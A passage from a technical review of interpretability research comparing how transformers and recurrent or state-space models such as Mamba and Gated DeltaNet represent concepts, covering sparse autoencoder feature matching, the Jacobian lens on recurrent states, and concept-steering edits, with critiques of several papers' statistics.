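An average of 0.74 is hard to interpret alone because some of the shortfall from 1 has causes other than architecture. Autoencoders start from random weights, so two trained on the same model can learn somewhat different features. Language models also start from random weights, and they see their training text in a random order. To measure these effects, Wang and colleagues repeated the matching within the transformer family.

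| Comparison | What differs | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| Two autoencoders on one Pythia model | The autoencoder's training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different random seeds | The above, and the language model's training | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | The above, and the architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall appears even when both autoencoders are trained on the same model. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model.

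The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates to match in Mamba but about 295,000 in the other Pythia model. The best match score tends to rise with the number of candidates, which would favour Mamba. The difference between a feature's two match scores also varied around the average. It lay between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of features, so some features matched much better in one model than in the other.

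Wang and colleagues also matched individual neurons, the single entries of a model's internal vectors, and found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. If a concept lies along one axis in one model and across many in the other, no pair of neurons will match even though both models have a direction for it. The result shows that searching a large set for the best match does not by itself produce a high correlation.

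The same procedure on the small RWKV-4 169M model gave nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations than for Mamba. The difference could come from how well the autoencoders trained, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that RWKV is less similar to transformers. A Pythia feature's best match in Mamba usually lay at about the same relative depth, so layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponded roughly to layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

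### Simple and complex features

Most of the features with the highest correlations were very simple, and many responded to a single token, such as a particular punctuation mark or word ending. Such matches are weak evidence that two models have learned the same concepts, because both models receive the identity of every token as input.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. Correlations fell as complexity rose, and complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features that share a theme can still correlate only modestly, for example if both respond to legal language but one is more active on contracts and the other on court rulings. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

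The correlations between the two Pythia models also fell for complex features, so the fall is not a sign that Mamba in particular lacks these concepts. But it makes the overall average less informative about concepts such as truth or refusal, which are closer to the complex end of the scale.

### A shared circuit with a one-token delay

Two models can have similar features but use them differently, so Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, a language model will often predict B. In transformers, this prediction comes mostly from two attention heads. The first copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, the second finds that position and raises the score for B.

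To find the equivalent in Mamba, they used a form of activation patching. They replaced values with those from a text in which B was a different token, and measured how much the score for B fell. They used 128 random sequences at each of five distances between the two A's. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points on average. Replacing the state in any other layer lowered it by no more than about 2.2.

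They then replaced the input to that layer's recurrence one token at a time. Replacing it at B had almost no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. This is possible because Mamba's short convolution combines information from A and B at the token after B, and the layer writes the combination into its state. When A appears again, the layer uses the state to recover B.

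Both models therefore store A together with B and use a later A to retrieve B, but Mamba stores the pair one token late. A probe trained on layer 17's state at the position of B could therefore miss it. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a second task, in which the model has to work out which of two people received an object, and they do not know why it occurs. Their comparison of the two circuits is qualitative and does not show whether the stored information is represented linearly.

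### The 99.98% figure

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported much closer agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller transformer Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and classified 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia.

They recorded only whether each feature was active on a token, counting any activation above zero. They then scored each pair of features by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is:

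$$J = \frac{\text{tokens with both features active}}{\text{tokens with at least one active}}$$

The best matches for Mamba's 12,288 features had scores between 0.234 and 0.412. After seeing this range, Nagaraj and colleagues chose to call a feature aligned if its score was above 0.35, and 12,285 features (99.98%) met this condition. With a cut-off of 0.5, none would have. Even for the pair with the highest score, 59% of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them. The 99.98% therefore does not mean that the models have nearly identical features.

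A low Jaccard score can still be good evidence of similarity if unrelated features would score much lower. Suppose that two unrelated features are active on fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens. Their expected score is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, their expected score is 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be impressive. If each is active on 55% of tokens, the expected score is 0.38, which is in the range Nagaraj and colleagues called aligned. A feature that is always active carries no information, yet it scores 0.40 against any feature that is active on 40% of tokens.

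Nagaraj and colleagues did not report how often their features were active, so we cannot tell which of these cases applies. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to activate rarely, but counting every activation above zero includes very weak ones. The scores also fall in a suspiciously narrow range, with nearly all between 0.35 and 0.41, while Wang and colleagues' correlations ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.95. This could happen if some Pythia features are active on most tokens and are the best match for many Mamba features.

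A better baseline would come from shuffling how the two models' activations are paired and then repeating the entire analysis, including any search for the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recommend this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled scores is evidence of similarity. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such baseline and call their categories descriptive.

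They also interpreted the three Mamba features that fell below the cut-off. One responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grade ranges, while its closest match in Pythia seemed to respond only to the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated kinds of formatting. But Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller autoencoder may combine unrelated things whichever model it is trained on. Pythia's larger set also gave each Mamba feature more possible matches, which could raise the best match scores. Overall, the study adds little to the evidence from Wang and colleagues.

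### Autoencoders that disagree about the same model

Even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too.

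Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had a clear meaning, so a single autoencoder probably misses some of the concepts a model represents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

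This seems to conflict with the average correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between autoencoders on one model, but they compared activations, while Paulo and Belrose compared vectors. Two features can be active on similar tokens and still have different vectors. The type of autoencoder also matters. Wang and colleagues penalised total activity, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used a type that keeps a limited number of the most active features, which they found to be less consistent across seeds.

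If a feature in one model has no match in the other, that is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept, because its autoencoder may have missed the concept or divided it differently. A close match is stronger evidence that the models share a feature, because two autoencoders found it independently.

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, with a separate output direction for each feature in each model, so there are no separate sets to match. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied one to a small mixture-of-experts model and a dense model. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that it overstated the similarity. But independently trained models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions,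 so the angles alone cannot show whether a feature is shared.

The researchers then trained a version that forced some features to have the same direction in both models. This version yielded 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. These counts depend partly on what the researchers required the models to share.

### Why matching features cannot prove linearity

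A sparse autoencoder always reconstructs activations as a sum of directions, whether or not the model encodes its concepts that way. Finding matching features in two models can therefore show that the models have similar structure, but not that the structure is linear.

The two-letter magnitude code from the small recurrent networks shows how features can match across networks and still miss a concept. That code represents the text AB as (1, 0.4) and BA as (0.4, 1). An autoencoder with two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs every state exactly. If a second network used the same code, its features would match the first network's with a correlation of 1. The features would measure how much of A and B each state contains, but neither autoencoder would have a feature for which letter comes second, and no linear probe could recover that letter in either network.

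Multidimensional concepts, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, cause a milder version of the problem, because an autoencoder can split one concept into several features. The comparison also leaves out any information in the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the features their autoencoders missed might differ more between models than those they found. Their autoencoders and those of Nagaraj and colleagues covered only the residual stream, so the matched features do not show how the recurrent state stores concepts.

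### Comparing geometry without autoencoders

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the overall arrangement of activations instead of individual features. It covers the residual streams of the transformers Pythia and Falcon and the state-space models Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. A single direction accounted for a large share of the variation between tokens in the transformers, while the variation in the Mamba models was spread much more evenly across directions.

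This difference did not seem to affect how easily probes could read facts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained linear probes that could use only a limited number of dimensions of the residual stream. With the same number of dimensions, probes reached similar accuracy in both kinds of model. Removing the directions with the most variation also reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

However, the probes' task was easy because they read the answer to a factual relation from the last token of the answer itself, such as "sitcom" in a sentence that describes *The Simpsons* as a sitcom. A probe could succeed by recognising the current word, even if the model had not connected it to the subject. Sharma and colleagues' test of Mamba and Pythia was harder because it started from the subject and required the answer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also note that their evidence is correlational, since they did not test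 whether the models use the information.

Tokens tended to have similar neighbours in the two architectures. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten tokens with the most similar activations in one model and counted how many were also among the ten nearest in the other. The overlap was high at corresponding depths. Gröger and colleagues show that the overlap between unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ tokens, or about 0.1% here. But some of the overlap may come from repeated words, since two occurrences of "the" could be close together in both models.

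Pythia reached its high similarity to Mamba after about 4% of its training, so the similarity does not depend on abilities that Pythia acquires late.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities between examples. CKA scores were much higher for examples of one factual relation than for general text. This gap is harder to interpret because Gröger and colleagues show that chance CKA scores rise when there are fewer examples relative to the model's width. The comparisons within a relation probably used far fewer examples than the 10,000 tokens of general text.

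The architectures also differ in how their activations change from layer to layer. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) found that transformers preserve more of the differences between tokens across layers, while activations in state-space models change more steadily.

These comparisons belong to a wider debate about the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. When Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for chance, most of the evidence that language and vision models converge in overall geometry disappeared, but the models still increasingly matched in which examples they represented as neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied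 to the highest score across layers, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. Gröger and colleagues tested only transformer language models, so their result does not directly address recurrent models.

### The same pattern with and without linear classes

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the question of whether models learn similar structure from the question of whether that structure is linear. They trained a transformer, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999.

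The first test was for patterns that repeat as the numbers increase. All four models had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as did every pretrained model examined, including Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi Linear. By this measure, the architectures had all learned the same features.

Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the last digit of each number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy, the transformer scored 72, Gated DeltaNet 70 and Mamba-2 80 with the same training algorithm. The LSTM remained near 0, although its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM's average embedding differed between last digits, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped.

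The LSTM may have lacked the concept of a last digit altogether, rather than encoding it non-linearly. Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings captured little more than how often each number appears in the training text. These frequencies follow the same repeating pattern, perhaps because people favour round numbers. In either case, the measure looked the same in every architecture, so it could not be used to tell whether a probe could read the concept.

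The modern recurrent models, like the transformer, learned linearly readable digits. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, its score rose from near 0 to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for odd versus even numbers. The training text and next-token objective stayed the same, so the network's design also affects whether a concept becomes linearly readable.

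## Reading and editing concepts in the recurrent state

The feature comparisons between Mamba and transformers covered only the residual stream. Unlike the residual stream, the recurrent state accumulates over the whole text, and in most newer models it is a matrix, so it isn't obvious that a concept could have a direction there.

### What a direction means in a recurrent state

A linear probe on a matrix state $S$ has a matrix of weights $D$, one for each entry:

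$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\, S_{ij}$$

The model's own readout, $Sq$, also has this form if we measure how far it points along some vector $u$:

$$u \cdot (S q) = \sum_{i,j} u_i\, q_j\, S_{ij}$$

This is a linear probe with weights $D = u q^\top$. Because the weights include the query, the model reads the same state along different directions at different tokens. A fixed direction can represent a concept only if the queries that retrieve it are similar enough.

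The direction also has to survive later updates. Suppose a researcher adds a small change $\delta s$ to one layer's state. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, the coefficients of the update depend on the layer's input, which comes from the layers below, so the edit does not alter them. Subtracting the original update from the edited one cancels everything the layer writes and leaves

$$\delta s_t = A_t\, \delta s_{t-1}$$

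For a fixed text, the edit therefore passes through the layer's memory linearly, whatever else the state contains. This is not guaranteed in an LSTM or a GRU, because their gates depend on the previous state.

An edit to the recurrent state can still change direction as the model processes later tokens. In Mamba-2 the edit only shrinks, but in Gated DeltaNet the delta rule can remove part of it. Mamba-3, the latest version of Mamba, rotates its state from token to token, so a direction in that state has a stable meaning only relative to the current rotation.

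### The Jacobian lens

A recurrent state has many coordinates, so a trained probe can easily overfit. The Jacobian lens avoids this because it uses no concept labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens for the residual stream and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

The lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final residual stream, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over tokens and a thousand prompts:

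$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the logit lens:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The result is a score for every vocabulary token. In a single prompt, the derivatives depend on how the model is using a concept there. Averaging keeps what is common to many contexts, so a high score means the activation generally makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it.

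The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction at layer $\ell$, which researchers can use for editing. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

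A concept can be present without appearing in the lens. The basic method covers only concepts with a single-token name, and it finds only the part of a representation that makes the model likely to say that name. When Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder, the lens part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. Even so, editing the lens part was much more effective at changing which word the model reported than editing the remainder.

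### Extending the lens to Mamba's state

In September 2026, Wang and Reid extended the lens to recurrent states. They flattened each layer's state into a vector $s_{\ell,t}$ and took derivatives with respect to that vector:

$$J^{\,s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad Z = \sum_{u} h_{\text{final},u}$$

The state affects the output by two routes. The layer reads it at the current token, and it also carries over into the next state. If $r_t$ is the derivative through the current readout and $g_t$ the full derivative, then

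$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

Working backwards from the end of the text gives the full derivative at every token. Wang and Reid also built a simpler lens that uses only $r_t$. Both map the state into the coordinates of the final residual stream, so their results can be added to those of the ordinary lens.

The main models were Mamba 2.8B (called Mamba-1 in the paper), Mamba-2 2.7B and two versions of Mamba-3 1.5B. The comparison models were the transformer Pythia-2.8B and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Each lens was fitted on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

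They then tested whether the lenses could find the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. The six kinds of task were multi-hop questions, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and typo correction. A concept's score depends on its best rank in any layer. The score is 1 for rank 1, about 0.5 for rank 10, and 0 for rank 100 or worse.

The table gives the scores for Mamba-2. The second column uses whichever of the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses worked best on the residual stream for each task. The last column gives the scores for a control that shuffles the state's coordinates before applying the lens.

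| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best lens | State | State and residual stream | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
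| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state did better than the residual stream on all six tasks. Part of its lead on arithmetic is because the Jacobian lens works poorly on Mamba-2's residual stream. The tuned lens scored 0.666 there, and against that score the state's lead falls from 0.335 to 0.129. The shuffled state scored low, so the state's size alone does not explain the result.

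This is good evidence that Mamba-2's state encodes many intermediate concepts linearly, because the lens is a fixed linear map followed by the model's own unembedding, and Wang and Reid fitted it without knowing which concepts they would test. A probe trained on labelled examples would be weaker evidence. The results for the other Mamba models were similar but less uniform. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five tasks in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in the other.

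Nemotron's results are harder to interpret. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one task when reading Nemotron's residual stream, and adding the state improved the score on four tasks. The KV cache of Nemotron's attention layers could hold the same concepts as the state, but Wang and Reid did not read it. Swapping the state and the cache between contexts would be a more direct way to compare them.

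### Concepts that stay in the state

Wang and Reid also followed individual concepts from token to token. In one prompt, they asked Mamba-2 what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt does not name Seattle, but both lenses showed "Seattle" at the end of the word "Needle". With the state lens at layer 28, "Seattle" stayed in first place until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell below rank 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

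A probe on the residual stream alone would therefore have missed the concept partway through the question. When a question required the month whose birthstone is emerald, however, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100. The model still answered correctly. Either the month was not in the state, or it was there in a form the lens could not detect.

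To measure persistence more broadly, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. At each point in the last quarter of the list, they counted how many earlier words were among the state lens's top five in at least one layer. The average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. In Pythia's residual stream, it was 2.1.

These numbers do not measure how much each model remembers. Mamba-2's count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when Wang and Reid used 63 of its layers instead of 23, and Nemotron has only 23 layers with a recurrent state. Another counting method gave 18.6 words for Mamba-2. The comparison with Pythia is also unequal, because a transformer keeps earlier words in its KV cache, which the lens did not cover. The test does show that words remain linearly readable in the state after the model has moved on to others.

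### Naming an edited concept

If the model uses the state's directions, editing them should change its output. Wang and Reid's simplest test prompts the model for a member of a category, such as a country. If the model would answer "Canada", the edit is meant to replace Canada's lens direction $a$ with Brazil's lens direction $b$. The edit succeeds if "Brazil" moves from below the top ten next tokens into the top five.

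Exchanging the two coordinates, as Gurnee and colleagues did, often failed. The exchange only helps if the activation lies further along $a$ than along $b$, which is not always true even when the model is about to say "Canada". Wang and Reid therefore proposed an edit that always moves toward the target:

$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

For example, let $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $x = (-2, 1)$. Exchanging the coordinates gives $(1, -2)$, which lowers the target's coordinate from 1 to −2. The new edit gives $(-4, 3)$, which raises it to 3. Because $a$ and $b$ have length one, the edit changes the activation's dot product with $b - a$ by $2|x \cdot a|(1 - a \cdot b)$, which is never negative.

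When Wang and Reid applied this edit to both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2, it succeeded in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the exchange. When they edited only the state, it succeeded in 258 trials and the exchange in one. Random edits of the same size to the state never succeeded, nor did the same edit in reverse. This edit is often larger than the exchange, so the comparison does not show which method works better at equal strength.

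These results extend the earlier state steering of Paulo and colleagues to many specific words, with controls for the size of the edit. But the lens defines Brazil's direction as the one that, on average, most directly raises the score for "Brazil", so the method nearly guarantees that the edit will make a model output the word. Success on this test does not show that the model treats Brazil as the country in question when it reasons about something else.

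### Using an edited concept

A stricter test is to ask a question whose answer depends on the edited concept. For example, if the answer is Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". Wang and Reid tried this edit on the four recurrent and hybrid models they steered, and all of them answered "Newton".

The table compares the two tests. The two-hop columns show for how many of the 90 questions the model gave the intended new answer, and the last column shows for how many it wrote the edited concept itself. Pythia has no recurrent state, so its results come from editing the residual stream alone.

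| Model | Named, state edit | Named, both edits | Two-hop answer, state edit | Two-hop answer, both edits | Edited concept instead, both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 96% | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 99% | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 93% | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 79% | 100% | 5 | 1 | 73 |
| Pythia | – | 75% | – | 2 | 72 |

Some of the failures are unrelated to how the models store concepts. Without any edit, Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly, so it could not have answered many of the edited versions either. The gap also appears in Pythia, a transformer, so it is not specific to recurrence.

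The form of the edit also matters. With an earlier version, which lacked the absolute value in the formula, Nemotron gave the intended answer on 31 questions, including 29 (59%) of the 49 it had originally answered correctly. That 59% is similar to the rates in Claude. The new edit may push so strongly toward a word that the model writes it immediately, but Wang and Reid did not test this explanation.

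In Nemotron, the 31 successes came from editing the residual stream, since editing it alone also gave 31 and editing the state alone gave none. This could mean Nemotron mainly uses the residual stream and its attention layers for these questions. But Wang and Reid edited the residual stream in 27 layers and the state in only 12, so the state edits may have been too limited to have an effect.

The best evidence that a model can use an edited concept in its state comes from Mamba-3. The new edit succeeded 16 times, compared with once for random directions. In one case, replacing "elephant" with "snake" in the state changed the answer to "tongue", as intended. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model wrote "snake" instead, and the number of successes fell from 16 to 0.

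They also tried removing concepts by deleting up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the state at every token, in the middle half of Mamba-2's layers. The model still gave all 37 of the answers it had originally got right. The information may have remained along other directions, as in Jiang's deletion tests, so this does not prove that the model ignores its state. But there is much less evidence that Mamba-2 uses these directions than that they are readable.

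In another experiment, Wang and Reid inserted a word's direction while a model read a question about whether it could detect an inserted thought. They then started the model's answer with a "yes" and checked which word it would write next. Nemotron named the inserted word in 93 of 99 trials when the direction was added to the state, and in none when it was added to the residual stream. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials with the state and 6 of 101 with the residual stream. With the state, Mamba-2 named it in 4 of 99 trials and Mamba-1 in none. The results show that, in some models, a concept added to the state remains available for a later answer. They do not show that a model can notice an edit by itself, because Wang and Reid supplied the "yes".

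### A hybrid listed as a transformer

Wang and Reid's comparison also lists Qwen3.6-27B under "Transformers". They took its results from their earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), which describes the model as a standard transformer with 64 layers.

The model is a hybrid that combines Gated DeltaNet with gated attention, according to a model card from NVIDIA (2026). The card from Qwen, the model's developer, lists 16 repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent.

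Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid, so Pythia is the only transformer in the comparison. With coordinate exchange, Pythia succeeded on 5 two-hop questions and the three Mamba models on 6 or 7, so there is no sign of a difference between transformers and recurrent models of similar size. Transformers look much easier to redirect only if Qwen is counted as one, because it gave the intended answer to 47 of 90 questions, by far the best result in the table. Its result suggests that edits to a large hybrid's residual stream can change its reasoning.

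For the word lists, Wang and Reid report that the lens found 0.7 earlier words in Qwen, but that figure also covers only the residual stream. Nobody read the states of Qwen's 48 recurrent layers, so we can't tell how many words they held.

### Features in the shape of a single write

The Jacobian lens can be used to search for words in the recurrent state, which holds the total of everything the model has written to it so far. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies the individual writes instead. In Gated DeltaNet, each write is an outer product, so it has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same vector.

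An ordinary sparse autoencoder on a flattened state would learn features that are arbitrary matrices, so one feature could mix many writes. Young restricted each feature to $v_i w_i^\top$, the form of a single write. For a head with a 128-by-128 state, this reduces each feature from 16,384 numbers to 256. Young trained the autoencoders on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, after subtracting the average state. In the head Young studied most closely, 316 of the 2,048 features were active at least once on held-out text.

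To test a feature, Young took a token where it was active, removed the model's own write from the state, inserted the feature in proportion to its activity, and let the model continue. Young then measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. For comparison, Young deleted the write without replacing it or inserted a random matrix of the same shape.

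The feature did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, which came from one head in each of three layers. Other heads in one of those layers gave similar results. In Mamba-2 370M, the figure was 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

Doing better than deletion is a modest standard. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with the write deleted, so the feature prevented about 63% of the damage. In layers 1 and 17, it prevented less than 30%. The size of the damage is also uncertain. In another test, deleting the writes wherever features in the largest group were active worsened the model's predictions by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with a median divergence above 1.

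The rank-one shape may not be why the features work. When Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the same head and approximated each of its features with the closest rank-one matrix, replacement beat deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the specialised features. In a single-head comparison in Mamba-2, the specialised features did better, 82.9% to 76.3%.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

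Young also derived a formula for how adding a feature to the state changes a token's score later in the text. In Gated DeltaNet, the added matrix changes at each step by

$$\delta S_t = \alpha_t\, \delta S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)$$

If $w_i$ is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, the term with $k_t k_t^\top$ has almost no effect, and the added matrix only shrinks by the product of the forget gates. A later query $q_t$ then reads it as $v_i$ times $w_i \cdot q_t$. Suppose also that the rest of the model passes $v_i$ on to the output with little change. The score of a token with unembedding direction $u$ should then change by about

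$$\Delta\,\text{score} \approx G\,(w_i \cdot q_t)\,(v_i \cdot u)$$

where $u$ is in the head's own coordinates and $G$ stands for the shrinking. Each factor corresponds to a condition for an edit to work. The edit must survive until the later token, that token's query must match $w_i$, and $v_i$ must favour the intended word. The same edit can therefore have a large effect in one context and none in another, even though it always adds the same matrix.

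Young reports that the formula explained 98% of the variance in measured effects ($R^2 = 0.98$), but this probably overstates its accuracy. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but says in the appendix that $G$ is fitted by least squares for each combination of prompt, feature and token. In a separate test of 2,000 single edits, the formula correctly predicted whether an edit would raise or lower a word's score 84.6% of the time, but it predicted the size of the change poorly ($R^2 = 0.06$).

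Young then used the formula to steer generated text by writing a word's preferred direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, with three times the strength of the model's own writes. This made the word appear in all 300 continuations where it had initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, compared with a third of them without the edit. The edit succeeded in 300 of the 1,200 trials overall (25.0%), so it never worked for the common, rare or topic-related words in the other three groups. At twice the strength, the overall success rate fell to 16.7%.

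### Where the write features fail

Several of these results did not transfer to other models. In one head of Qwen3.5-4B, a larger version of the same hybrid, replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder for this model reconstructed states more accurately than the smaller model's, so poor training is not the obvious cause. Young's explanation is that an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct a state well without learning the directions of individual writes.

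The score formula also failed in that model and in Mamba-2, where $R^2$ was slightly negative, so always predicting the average effect would have been more accurate. The steering method based on the formula had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. In RWKV-7, replacement beat deletion only 45.3% of the time.

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both add an outer product of two vectors to the state at each token, but Mamba-2 uses a simpler form of decay for the old state. The weaker match between features and writes in Mamba-2 is therefore probably not due to a difference in how the models write, although Young suggests that it arises because Mamba-2's writes are "diagonal".

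One kind of state edit did change the 4-billion-parameter model's output. In layer 9, amplifying the features that were most active at the ends of sentences reduced the number of line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while amplifying random features twice as strongly did not reduce it. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words had no effect in a head of layer 12, where the features barely distinguished proper nouns from other words.

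When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random weights, fewer than 1% of the features had a close match in the new set. The results support the claim that rank-one directions can replace many of a small model's writes, but they don't identify a fixed set of concepts that the model stores.

### Probes that failed on Mamba's final state

By contrast, Wagh and Singh concluded in May 2026 that the raw state of Mamba-130M is almost useless for telling sentences apart. They trained a small classifier to predict, from the state after a sentence's last token, whether the sentence was grammatical. The classifier labelled all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, including the 322 ungrammatical ones. They got the same result with three random seeds.

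They also compared the states of unrelated sentences, on topics such as cats and quantum mechanics. The average cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction. They argue that the state converges on nearly the same direction for every sentence, so a classifier has nothing to learn from.

But a classifier on the same final states predicted the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, about five points below the classifier on averaged token outputs. The result comes from one seed, but a classifier with effectively constant input could not have come close to it. The state must therefore contain readable information about sentiment, even if the classifier could not detect grammaticality.

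A linear probe can still separate states that have high cosine similarity. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Wagh and Singh did not subtract the average before they compared states.

Their other results suggest that near-parallel vectors were not the cause of the failure. When they took Mamba's token outputs at regular intervals instead of its state, the average similarity on one benchmark was also 0.9999. A classifier on these outputs still predicted grammaticality with a correlation of 0.246, close to the best of their Mamba methods. For RoBERTa's summary token, the similarity was 0.9985 and the correlation 0.265.

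A more likely problem is how Wagh and Singh reduced the state to a vector. Mamba weights the 16 state numbers in each channel by $C_t$, which depends on the current token, but they took the plain average, which can lose information. Suppose a channel had only two numbers, and one sentence left it at (3, −3) and another at (−3, 3). Both average to 0, but weighting by $C_t = (1, 0)$ gives 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second.

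### Why the results are compatible

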